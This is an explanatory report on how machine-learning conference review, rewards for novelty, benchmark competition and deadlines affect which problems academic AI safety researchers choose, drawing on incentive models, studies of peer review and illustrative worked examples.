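# How novelty, benchmarks and conference deadlines shape academic AI safety research

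## How machine-learning papers are published, and where safety research fits

AI safety research is meant to prevent harm from AI systems. Most academics who do it work in machine learning, the branch of computer science that studies programs that learn from data. Like their colleagues, they publish at a small number of large annual conferences. The three best-known general ones are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Safety papers at these conferences have the same review process, review form and deadlines as papers on computer vision or optimization, so the conferences reward the same things in safety research as in other machine-learning research.

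### From submission to decision

Under the NeurIPS 2026 calendar, for example, authors registered a title and abstract by 4 May and uploaded the full paper by 6 May. The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) limits the main text to nine pages, including figures and tables. It allows proofs and experimental details in an appendix outside the limit, but reviewers don't have to read the appendix, so the argument for the paper has to fit into the nine pages. The handbook also makes review double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not see each other's names.

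The reviewers are other researchers, many of whom have papers in the same round. They bid on the submissions they would like to read, and the organisers use the bids to assign papers. Each reviewer rates a paper from 1 to 4 on quality (whether the evidence supports the claims), clarity, significance (whether others are likely to use the results or build on them) and originality, then gives it an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, reads the reviews and writes a first summary of what the authors would have to answer to change the outcome.

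Authors saw all this on 22 July. They had five days to write a first reply, called the rebuttal, of up to 10,000 characters per review, and then a week to discuss the paper with the reviewers and the area chair. A rebuttal may contain new results, but the authors cannot upload a revised paper, and the recommendation still rests on the version from May. ICLR, by contrast, lets authors revise during the discussion. The reviewers and the area chair continued the discussion without the authors until 10 August. Area chairs then settled their recommendations with more senior colleagues, and authors learned the result on 24 September. An accepted paper can have a tenth page, and one of its authors has to present it in person in December, about seven months after the upload.

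Most submissions are rejected. NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track submissions, or 24.5%, according to root's *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm* (2025), a forum post relaying the official figures. Researchers usually send a rejected paper to the next conference, and the conference calendars make this easy. The full-paper deadline for ICLR 2027 was the day after the NeurIPS 2026 decisions, although abstracts were due a week earlier, before NeurIPS authors knew their results. ICML has so far published only planned dates for 2027.

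| Conference | Full paper due | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 |
| ICLR 2027 | 25 September 2026 | 16 December 2026 |
| ICML 2027 (planned) | 22 January 2027 | 3 May 2027 |

NeurIPS and ICLR both forbid authors to have the same paper under review at another conference or journal, so authors must submit to one venue at a time. A paper rejected by the first two conferences in the table and accepted by the third spends a year in review. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, argue that the delay itself hurts a paper's chances, because the paper is often no longer novel enough by the second attempt. They do not measure this effect, but it is plausible because others may publish the same idea in the meantime.

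A rejection is also weaker evidence about a paper than it looks. Qi and colleagues won one of the best-paper awards at ICLR 2025 for work on the safety training of language models. NeurIPS had rejected the same work the year before. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) quotes the award-winning paper's senior author as saying that the key contributions had not changed significantly between the two submissions. This is a single case, picked because it is striking, but it explains why authors resubmit without rethinking the work.

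### Preprints, workshops and tracks

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review, usually on the arXiv server. An author could post a NeurIPS submission there in May, months before the reviewers reached a verdict, and readers would cite it straight away. NeurIPS treats preprints and published papers alike when deciding which work came first. Another researcher's preprint from February 2026 counted as earlier work, so reviewers could judge a submission's originality against it. A preprint that appeared after 1 March generally counted as contemporaneous and could not be the reason for a rejection.

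A workshop is a smaller meeting on a single topic, attached to a conference, where people present work in progress. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops for its December meetings, out of 454 valid proposals. Authors get decisions faster from workshops. The suggested deadline for contributions was 29 August, and authors had to have a reply by 29 September. ICLR does not count a workshop paper as prior publication if the workshop has no published proceedings, so authors can submit the same paper to a main conference afterwards.

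A track is a part of a conference with its own call for papers and review criteria. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* lists a main track, a track for evaluations and datasets, and a track for position papers, in which authors argue for a view about the field instead of reporting a new method or experiment. Authors choose a track when they submit and cannot switch later. Papers on new methods go to the main track by default, and the other two tracks are newer.

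### Why conferences and not journals

In computing, the conference paper is usually the final product, whereas in most sciences a conference talk leads to a journal article. In 1999 the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents computing departments and laboratories in North America, explained why in a memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. A conference paper reached print in seven months, against one to two years for a journal article. Its authors also presented it to their peers, and it received four or five reviews instead of two or three. The CRA acknowledged two drawbacks, the page limit and the short time for polishing a paper. The memo's figures date from 1994, but the seven months still match the NeurIPS calendar.

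Computing's preference for conferences has lasted. In *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, a more recent CRA document, Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) describe peer-reviewed conferences as the field's primary venue, on a par with journals or preferred to them. Vrettas and Sanderson, in *Conferences vs. journals in computer science*, compared citations to over 195,000 conference papers and 108,000 journal papers and likewise found that the discipline values conferences highly.

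For an academic, an acceptance at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR counts much like an article in a leading journal does in biology or economics. Chen and colleagues describe immense pressure on doctoral students to publish at the top conferences, and Amato and colleagues note that a student in some areas of computing may publish several papers a year.

The 1999 memo also argues that a computing paper must show that the new thing it presents is better, a conclusion drawn from Fred Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina. Discovering a fact about nature is a contribution, however small the fact, but computer scientists mostly study things that people have made, and anyone can make something new.

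The standard way to show that in machine learning is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models or methods. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. A model names the object in each picture, and its score is the share it gets right. A safety benchmark might consist of several hundred harmful requests, with the share that a model refuses as the score. The state of the art is the best result reported so far on a benchmark. If the best published method labels 90% of the pictures correctly and a new one reaches 91%, the new one becomes the state of the art. A reviewer with several papers to get through can check such a claim in a minute.

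### What counts as safety research, and where it appears

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They show that people in the field often use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems or for a branch of safety engineering.

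Much of the technical safety work falls under four headings. Robustness researchers try to keep a system working when its inputs are unusual or chosen by an attacker. Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model's internal computations produce its outputs. Alignment researchers try to make systems pursue what people intend, and safety evaluators test what harmful things a system can or will do. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, an influential 2021 roadmap by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, divides the field slightly differently, into robustness, monitoring (identifying hazards), alignment, and reducing the hazards of deployment.

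How safety is defined affects any judgement of what academics neglect. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two publication databases for work on machine learning whose title, abstract or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following citations and ended with 383, on subjects ranging from classifiers that tolerate noisy data to agents that learn under safety constraints. A reader who reserves the word "safety" for catastrophic risk will find much less safety research in these papers than one who uses it broadly.

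Safety research appears in several places besides the general conferences, which differ in how they list it. ICLR includes safety in a topic called "societal considerations", while the NeurIPS topic list for 2026 has no entry for it. Research on attacks often goes to computer-security conferences such as the USENIX Security Symposium, though some writers would not call that work safety research. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), for example, limits safety to unintended harm in settings without an adversary, which would put much robustness research in a different field. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish their own research reports, often without outside peer review. Other work remains a preprint. Some, especially on alignment, is posted on the online forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where researchers publish arguments and early results and readers respond in the comments.

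Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review leaves out the forums and includes only some of the preprints, and that their search ended in November 2023. These gaps make it harder to tell how conferences affect safety research, because peer-reviewed papers are the easiest to count. If a problem is rare among those papers, academics may be neglecting it or writing about it elsewhere.

### The charge

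Critics argue that this system's rewards for novelty, benchmark scores and speed draw academics towards safety problems that are easy to publish and away from those that matter most. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose a doctoral student is choosing between two projects. One modifies an existing defence against attacks, will probably raise the score on a known benchmark, and can be ready for the next deadline. The other would check whether a widely used safety test measures what people think it measures. It may take a year, involves no new method, and may show that the test is fine. Even if the student believes the second project is more important, the first is the safer choice for someone who needs papers to finish a degree and find a job.

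People who run the conferences share part of the worry. The NeurIPS handbook tells area chairs that unfashionable subjects often do not get fair treatment, and reminds them that a new approach cannot match the state of the art at first. ICLR's 2027 call asks experienced authors for their "slow science". These admissions by well-placed people are some evidence of a problem, but they are not measurements of it. Similar complaints arise outside safety research. *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025) records symposium participants saying that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR often prioritize new methods and larger datasets over real-world impact.

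The charge combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that publication rewards change which safety problems academics choose, compared with what they would study under other rewards. The second is that the problems they choose as a result matter less. The first could be true and the second false, because problems that are easy to publish are often ones where people can tell whether they are making progress. Without that, years of work on an important problem can produce nothing anyone can use.

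## How publication rewards affect the choice of problem

A hiring committee can count a candidate's papers in a minute, but judging whether the candidate worked on the right problems takes much longer, and sometimes nobody can tell for years. Economists have a model of jobs in which an employer can measure only part of the work, and it gives a clear reason to expect that publication rewards change what academics study.

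### Rewarding part of a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over whether to pay schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. Such pay gives teachers a reason to work harder at the basic skills the tests measure, and to take the time from things the tests miss, such as encouraging curiosity.

In a simple version of the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. The worker earns a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. A given amount of total effort is equally tiring however the worker divides it, but only effort on the first task earns a bonus. The worker therefore puts all the effort into the first task, however small the bonus.

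Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a job is worth nothing without its unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. They assume that people are content to work up to some limit, even without a bonus, and that below it they don't mind how they divide their effort, so the employer can ask for a sensible mix.

The result changes if the tasks affect each other's cost in a different way. In the more general version, the best bonus is a fraction with this numerator:

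B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the cost of further effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. If time spent on one task leaves less for the other, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller. If practice at one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and a larger bonus is better for both tasks.

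Academics are measured on getting papers accepted, not on choosing an important problem and checking the answer carefully. These tasks compete in the month before a deadline. They may compete less over a whole doctorate, since a student who has built a standard defence against attacks is probably better placed to find out why such defences fail. The size of the distortion is therefore an empirical question. The fixed-wage remedy is also harder to apply in academia, because no single employer sets the rewards. If one university stopped counting papers, its students would still enter a job market where other universities count them.

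### Two projects, with invented numbers

In an example with invented figures, the doctoral student is choosing between two projects. Project A, a variation on a known method, is certain to be worth 1 unit to the field. Project B, an attempt at a question that few people have tried, has a 30% chance of being worth 20 units and is otherwise worth nothing.

| | Project A | Project B |
| --- | --- | --- |
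| Months of work | 4 | 18 |
| Chance of acceptance | 35% | 25% |
| Expected papers per month | 0.0875 | 0.0139 |
| Expected value per month | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Project A yields about 6.3 times as many papers a month as B, while B yields a third more expected value. B is also riskier for the student. In three years, a student can complete nine projects like A or two like B. If the student submits each paper once, the chance of having none accepted is about 2% with nine projects like A and 56% with two like B. That risk matters less to a field with hundreds of students than to a single student looking for a job.

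B's lead in value disappears if its chance of success is 22.5% instead of 30%, if success is worth 15 units instead of 20, or if the work takes 24 months. Nobody can estimate these quantities that precisely in advance, so a critic who calls A marginal and B important is relying on judgement. The table also includes a project's value whether or not reviewers accept the paper, which is reasonable when people read preprints. If only accepted papers were useful, and reviewers accepted successful and failed versions of B equally often, A would be slightly ahead (0.088 against 0.083).

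A's lead in papers is much harder to overturn. Even if reviewers accepted every paper from B, it would yield only 0.056 papers a month, still fewer than A. If each paper could be submitted three times with the same odds each time, A would still yield 5.6 times as many papers as B. B would be the better career choice only if hiring committees valued one of its papers at more than six of A's.

### Selection without strategy

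The same drift can occur without anyone weighing up the rewards as the student in the example does. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue this in *The natural selection of bad science*, using a simulation of 100 laboratories.

In the model, each laboratory has an effort level, e, between 1 and 100, which represents how careful its methods are. In each round it starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e, so more careful laboratories start fewer studies. One in ten new hypotheses is true. A laboratory detects a true hypothesis with probability W, its power, and mistakes a false one for true with probability W / (1 + (1 − W)e). Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

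In the evolutionary step, the program then draws ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest. It draws ten at random again and copies the one that has gained the most from publishing, occasionally with a small random change. The copy represents a former student who sets up a new laboratory and keeps the habits of the one where they trained.

When Smaldino and McElreath held power at 0.8 and started every laboratory at an effort of 75, the false-positive rate began at 5%. Average effort then fell, even though no laboratory cheated or changed its methods, because laboratories that happened to be less careful published more and so left more copies. According to the model's formulas, a laboratory at the starting effort publishes about 0.08 new findings a round, and 36% of them are false. At the lowest effort it publishes 0.68, and 88% are false.

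Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model and made the penalty for a failed replication 100 times the reward for a new finding. Effort still fell to the minimum, but more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. Some careless laboratories escaped detection by luck, and they had the best records.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and got the same main result. They also found a coding error in the part that let laboratories' replication rates evolve. After they fixed it, the simulated laboratories did almost nothing but replications for a while, because careless replications were easy to publish, and later went back to careless new work.

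Smaldino and McElreath say their model requires that negative results are harder to publish, that less effort leads to more output, or both. Both conditions seem likely in machine learning, but their evidence from real science comes from social and behavioural research. Across 44 reviews of that research from 1960 to 2011, the average statistical power to detect a small effect was 0.24, with no improvement over time. This fits the model, but they do not treat it as conclusive.

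The simulation is less relevant to the choice of problem, because it treats all hypotheses as equally important and models only careless methods. Smaldino and McElreath extend the argument to problem choice only in their discussion, where they warn that people who take on questions needing years of work may end up without jobs. The extension is plausible, since students can pick up a preference for quick projects from a supervisor as easily as a statistical habit, but the simulation does not test it.

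Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, reach a more hopeful result by assuming that laboratories can spend effort on theory, which helps them pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true. In their model, this option promotes better science even under pressure to publish, because laboratories can get more positive results to publish by picking better hypotheses, not only by being careless.

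### What biomedical researchers choose

Most data on which problems researchers actually choose come from other fields. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans analyzed about 6.5 million abstracts in biomedicine and chemistry for *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013; published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015). They treated two chemicals as linked if the same abstract mentioned both, then checked whether each link was already in the literature.

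From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links between chemicals repeated known ones. Another 12.4% joined known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical that was new to the literature. These proportions hardly changed, although the number of untried links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones. More than 60% of the papers made no new connection, according to a university news release, *Pressure to 'publish or perish' may discourage innovative research, study suggests* (2015).

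Riskier papers earned more citations. In the three years after publication, papers with only repeated links received 8.38 citations on average, papers with a new link 11.00, and papers with a new chemical 12.90. Whether the extra citations justify the risk depends on how often risky projects fail. A researcher who cares only about expected citations should choose a new-link project over a repeat project if it is more than 76% as likely to succeed (8.38 divided by 11.00). For a new-chemical project, the threshold is 65%. Foster and colleagues think the actual relative chances of success are below these thresholds, and conclude that the extra citations do not make up for the risk on average.

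The conclusion rests on a judgement about how often projects fail, which could not be checked because failed projects leave no abstracts. The missing failures also make researchers look more cautious than they are. Still, the break-even figures are high enough that the judgement seems reasonable.

Prizes may explain why anyone takes the risk. Winners of 137 awards in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals and new links between chemicals more often than other authors. A later study, *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024), also found 7,353 prizewinners more innovative than non-winners with similar productivity and citations. But researchers usually win prizes long after securing a permanent post, so prizes are of little help to a student choosing a first project.

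Some evidence also suggests that caution slows a field down. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) describes a companion study, by some of the same researchers, that compared thousands of search strategies by computer. The efficient strategies involved more risk as a field matured, whereas real researchers concentrated more on well-studied molecules.

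These results do not transfer directly to machine learning. A new pair of chemicals is a crude sign of originality, and conference reviewers explicitly score papers for originality, so a pure repeat would have difficulty getting accepted. The break-even calculation still applies, because a higher reward for success can be too small to justify the risk if failure means no paper.

### Competition for credit can spread researchers out

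Some philosophers of science think the pursuit of credit benefits research. Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a community often does best when some members pursue a less promising approach, in case the favourite fails. Researchers who cared only about the truth might all choose the favourite, but those who want credit have a reason to leave a crowded approach, because each person working on it has a smaller chance of being the one who succeeds.

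Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nine researchers can choose between a method with a 60% chance of solving a problem and another with a 30% chance, and that those who pick a successful method share the credit equally. If all nine choose the better method, each can expect about 0.07 of the credit, while the first to switch can expect 0.30. People keep switching until six are on the first method and three on the second, where everyone can expect 0.10. If the methods succeed or fail independently, this split raises the chance that at least one works from 60% to 72%.

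In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens applies similar reasoning to the priority rule, by which the first person to make a discovery gets the credit and close rivals get almost none. He argues that the rule allocates effort among research programmes in a way that benefits society, especially where a second success adds little to the first.

### When each account should hold

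Kitcher's mechanism depends on crowding putting researchers at a disadvantage, and in much of machine learning that disadvantage looks small. After one group sets a new state of the art on a benchmark, another can beat it and publish too. The NeurIPS rule on contemporaneous preprints also protects authors from close rivals. And a popular topic has more reviewers who understand it and more authors who might cite the result. A researcher who leaves it for a neglected safety problem gives up these advantages and may gain little from the lack of competition.

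Credit also has to follow success, which requires that other people can recognise the success. A researcher who breaks a well-known defence can demonstrate the attack to anyone, so competition should draw people to such work. Someone who confirms that a safety test is sound has much less to show. Strevens's condition also fails here, because a second independent check of a safety test can be worth nearly as much as the first.

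Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that incentives and luck can lead a field to adopt poorly justified goals. They point to the decades in which AI researchers neglected deep learning, the approach behind today's systems. Competition for credit failed to bring many people to this promising approach, but enough of them stayed with it to make it work.

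Which account fits may depend on how reviewers behave. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on both the multitask model and the evolutionary one. In its game, authors choose between exploratory work and work aimed at acceptance, and reviewers choose between reading carefully and relying on quick signs of merit. If y is the share of reviews that rely on quick signs, the extra payoff from aiming at acceptance is a + by. When a is negative and a + b is positive, exploratory work has the higher payoff if y is below −a/b, and work aimed at acceptance has the higher payoff if y is above it. Reviewers face a similar threshold, because more papers aimed at acceptance add to their workload and make quick reading more tempting.

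In Liu and colleagues' model, the same conference rules can support two stable outcomes, one with exploratory work and careful review and one with neither. In the second, an author who switches to exploratory work gets hurried reviewers, and a reviewer who switches to careful reading takes on more work for little reward. This explains how researchers could all dislike a system and still keep it going. The model uses illustrative numbers, and Liu and colleagues do not claim to forecast what any conference will do.

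The pressure should also be strongest for students and untenured staff. Foster and colleagues therefore suggest separating job security from productivity early in a career, and funding people instead of projects. A tenured professor already has something close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage and can risk a project like B. But professors do much of their research with students, who still need papers to find a job.

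## What reviewers reward when they ask for novelty

Students who need papers have to convince reviewers that their work is new, and work can be new in two ways. A paper has technical novelty if it contains a method, component or setting that nobody has published before, however close it is to existing work. For example, adding one term to the training objective of a known defence counts as technical novelty. Intellectual distance is how far a paper departs from its field's questions and assumptions. A paper arguing that researchers should stop judging safety by how often a model refuses harmful requests would have a lot of intellectual distance, even if it introduced no new method.

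Critics say conference review rewards technical novelty and penalises papers that depart from the field's usual thinking. This is plausible, because a reviewer can check technical novelty by looking for earlier papers, but has to rethink what counts as good evidence when a paper rejects the field's assumptions. However, most measurements of how reviewers treat novelty come from medicine, biology and physics.

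### A penalty for novel proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment run within a grant competition at a US medical school. The competition attracted 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. The organisers recruited 142 researchers from the school and gave each of them 15 randomly chosen proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The double-blind reviews produced 2,130 scores.

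A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of life-science publications. After allowing for topic, the author's record and features of the text, they estimated that the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, or about one standard deviation. Among the less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty, and the penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth.

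The random assignment supports this result less than it seems to, because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. It supports a different finding, that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The difference was about one point between the closest and most distant proposals. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more faults. (They call the gap between an evaluator's expertise and a proposal "intellectual distance", but this report uses that term differently.)

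The novelty penalty is a correlation based on fewer proposals than the headline numbers suggest. Boudreau and colleagues had the necessary background data for only 689 scores. At about 14 scores per proposal, that is roughly 50 proposals, with perhaps ten in the most novel fifth. The raw correlation between novelty and score was only −0.03, so the penalty appears only after statistical adjustment. It remained after further controls, at 3.10 points. An earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), attributed only a minority of the penalty to doubts about whether novel projects were feasible. But Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

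### A premium for novel manuscripts

In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) found the opposite for finished papers. They analyzed review files for 27,323 manuscripts submitted to two biology journals, *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 47 physical science journals. The average acceptance rate was 32%.

They measured novelty from reference lists. For every pair of journals that a manuscript cites, they counted how many papers published that year cite both, and compared the count with what random citing would produce:

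z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation of the expected count

A low z-score means a pair is unusual. A manuscript's novelty depends on the z-score at the 10th percentile of its pairs, reversed so that a higher value means more novelty. Its conventionality depends on the median z-score. A manuscript can score high on both if most of its pairs are common and a few are very rare.

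The journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, other things being equal. They accepted the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional, although *Cell* was an exception and accepted conventional manuscripts less often than unconventional ones. Manuscripts that were high in both novelty and conventionality generally did best. That last result comes closest to supporting the charge, because a few unusual combinations in an otherwise familiar literature look a lot like technical novelty with little intellectual distance.

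Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. They sent the most novel fifth of manuscripts out for review 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Reviewers were close to neutral overall, though those at the physics journals slightly favoured novel work. Among manuscripts that reviewers liked equally, editors then accepted the most novel fifth 7.0 points more often, and at *Cell* the gap was 18.1 points. NeurIPS has no equivalent of an editor who picks the most interesting submissions to send out for review, so the reviewers' neutrality is probably a better guide to conferences than the journals' overall preference for novelty.

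The sample also leaves out many rejected manuscripts, including about half of those that *Cell* turned down, mostly because Teplitskiy and colleagues could not find a published version. If the most novel manuscripts were also the least likely to be published elsewhere, the data would overstate how much journals favor novelty.

### Recognition that comes late

Hiring committees often look at citations and the standing of the journal, and very novel papers do poorly on both at first. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) tracked 15 years of citations to about 660,000 articles published in 2001. They looked for articles that cited a pair of journals no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, and weighted each new pair by 1 minus the similarity of the two journals. Journals are similar if other papers tend to cite them alongside the same third journals,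 so a new pair from unrelated fields adds more to an article's score. Only 11% of articles made any new pair. Wang and colleagues called an article highly novel if it scored in the top 1% of its field.

Over 15 years, a highly novel article had 57% higher odds than a non-novel one of being among the 1% most cited. When citations were counted over less than three years, it was less likely to be in that group, and its advantage appeared only from the fourth year. It also had 15% higher odds of being among the 10% least cited. Highly novel articles had 95% higher odds of being among the articles most cited by other fields, but no significant advantage in their own. They appeared in journals with impact factors (a measure of recent citations per article) 17% lower than those of the journals that published comparable articles.

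For a student, the timing of citations matters as much as their eventual total. Someone who publishes a novel paper in the third year of a doctorate may be applying for jobs before other researchers start to cite it. Novel papers can also take longer to review. Information Matters' *higher novelty longer handling process* (2022), an essay on a study by Liang, Mao and Li, links higher novelty to longer handling across some 700,000 publications. A conference has to decide by a fixed date and can't wait for a slow reviewer as a journal can, so a paper that needs more thought may not get it.

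### Why the studies disagree

Teplitskiy and colleagues favour an explanation from a model by Gross and Bergstrom. An idea can only change people's minds if they doubted it beforehand. A finished paper has results that can overcome that doubt, but a proposal does not. Unbiased reviewers could therefore reject novel proposals and accept novel papers.

The stage of the work can't be the whole explanation, though. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Machado of 139 Austrian grant proposals, in which human reviewers were more likely to select those that people rated as more novel. Machado relied on people's opinions of novelty, whereas Boudreau and colleagues, who also studied proposals, counted keywords. People may call a proposal novel partly because they like it.

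The studies also look at different degrees of novelty. If only 11% of articles contain a new pair of journals, the "most novel fifth" at Teplitskiy's 49 journals probably includes many papers whose combinations are rare but not new. Wang and colleagues looked at the top 1%. Reviewers may welcome moderate novelty but distrust a lot of it, as the curve in the grant experiment suggests, and that would make the three sets of results compatible.

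None of these measures captures intellectual distance well. A paper that applies a standard classifier to hospital records will cite medical journals alongside machine-learning ones and look novel, even though its question is routine. A paper arguing that a whole family of safety tests rests on a mistake may cite only the papers it criticises, and so look conventional. *The field factor*, a study of industry's role in science, separates the breadth of new combinations from the distance between the pieces of knowledge they join. This is better, but a paper can still link distant fields without questioning the assumptions of either. So there is reasonably good evidence that reviewers like new elements in otherwise familiar work, but only indirect evidence that they penalise departures from the field's assumptions.

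### Novelty in machine-learning papers

Evidence from machine learning mostly concerns what authors write, not how reviewers decide. Abeba Birhane and colleagues coded the values expressed in 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, in work that also appears in the thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2022). They examined more than 3,500 sentences from abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions. Agreement between coders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

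*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that the study's 2021 preprint found performance expressed as a value in 87% of the papers, more than any other value. Novelty and building on earlier work were also common, a pairing that resembles the mix of novelty and conventionality that did best at the journals. But the sample contains only successful papers, so it can't show whether reviewers rejected others for lacking these values, and its newest papers are seven years old. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) takes a similar approach and also lists performance and novelty among ten common values, along with simplicity and the understanding of phenomena.

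A demand for technical novelty can also affect how authors present their work. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) described four bad habits they thought were spreading. One was "mathiness", using mathematics to impress or obscure instead of to clarify. Another was failing to identify where an improvement came from. Authors might credit a change in a model's design when the gain came from tuning hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. An author who expects reviewers to want a new method has a reason to do this, since better tuning is hard to present as a contribution. Lipton and Steinhardt were giving their impression of the field and did not count how often this happened.

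The complaint is still current. In *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) describes a "complexity premium", in which reviewers take large models and intricate theory as signs of depth and undervalue simple experiments that isolate a mechanism. This claim, too, is argued rather than measured.

### What NeurIPS asks for, and whether reviewers follow it

NeurIPS does not formally require technical novelty. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its general guidelines for the main track that "originality does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method", and that a paper offering new insights by evaluating existing methods is "equally valuable". Reviewers may also credit a new problem framing or metric, or a new combination of known techniques if the authors explain the reasoning behind it. A reviewer who rejects a careful evaluation only because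 it has no new method is therefore misapplying the criteria.

Reviewers may not follow such wording. Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that scientific institutions everywhere say they support novelty while many insiders say they do the opposite, so a published criterion is poor evidence of what reviewers do. None of the studies above tests how reviewers apply the NeurIPS guidelines.

ICLR reviews from 2022 could help show whether reviewers value new findings as much as new methods, because reviewers scored "technical novelty and significance" and "empirical novelty and significance" separately. If they valued both equally, papers that scored high only on the empirical side should have fared as well as papers that scored high only on the technical side. *Automated Novelty Evaluation of Academic Paper* (2025) used reviews of this kind to train software to judge the novelty of methods, but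 it kept only the technical score and did not make this comparison.

Any such test would have to account for other influences on reviewers. Jung, Pyeon and Heo (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, analysed more than 28,000 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 and found that clearer writing and earlier submission were correlated with acceptance. These are correlations too, and authors with strong papers may finish sooner.

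### Three safety papers

Three invented examples show where safety researchers could run into trouble. In the first, a team takes a well-known experiment in which training removed a harmful behaviour from a model, repeats it on several newer models, and gets the same result. This replication has neither technical novelty nor intellectual distance. Other researchers can rely on the finding with more confidence, but a reviewer who has to name a new insight will struggle to find one. A failed replication at least contradicts the earlier finding, although NeurIPS sets a high bar for originality in its separate category for negative results.

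Another team takes an existing filter for harmful requests and tests it carefully in several languages and in long conversations. The general guidelines clearly allow this paper. But if the authors doubt that reviewers will follow the guidelines, they have a reason to make a small change to the filter and present the result as a new method. The change may contribute nothing, and describing it takes up space in a nine-page paper that they could have used for the test.

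A third paper argues, without experiments, that harm depends on the institutions around a model, so tests of the model alone answer the wrong question. It has high intellectual distance but no technical novelty. Much like a grant applicant, its author has no results that might change sceptical reviewers' minds. NeurIPS has a "Concept & Feasibility" category for highly novel ideas that are too broad to validate in one paper. It accepts conceptual arguments as part of the support for a claim, but the support must be strong, and reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is enough on its own. Reviewers who reject such a paper aren't necessarily biased. They can check an experiment for known mistakes, such as a missing baseline, but they have no comparable checklist for an argument about what the field should be asking.

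## How competition on benchmarks works and where it misleads

A benchmark lets reviewers compare two papers without repeating either experiment. It also gives them a way to check a paper's results, which they lack when a paper argues about which questions the field should ask.

### Why benchmarks spread

Until the late 1980s, AI researchers had no shared standard for settling disputes between rival approaches. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, describe how funders, above all the US defence research agency DARPA, then pushed the field towards well-specified tasks with clear metrics. In this arrangement, called the Common Task Framework, every group works on the same data, the organisers hold some of it back for testing, and a program computes the scores. Funders could see who was ahead without judging the theory behind each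 system. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces how this aid to funding decisions became the main way to evaluate models.

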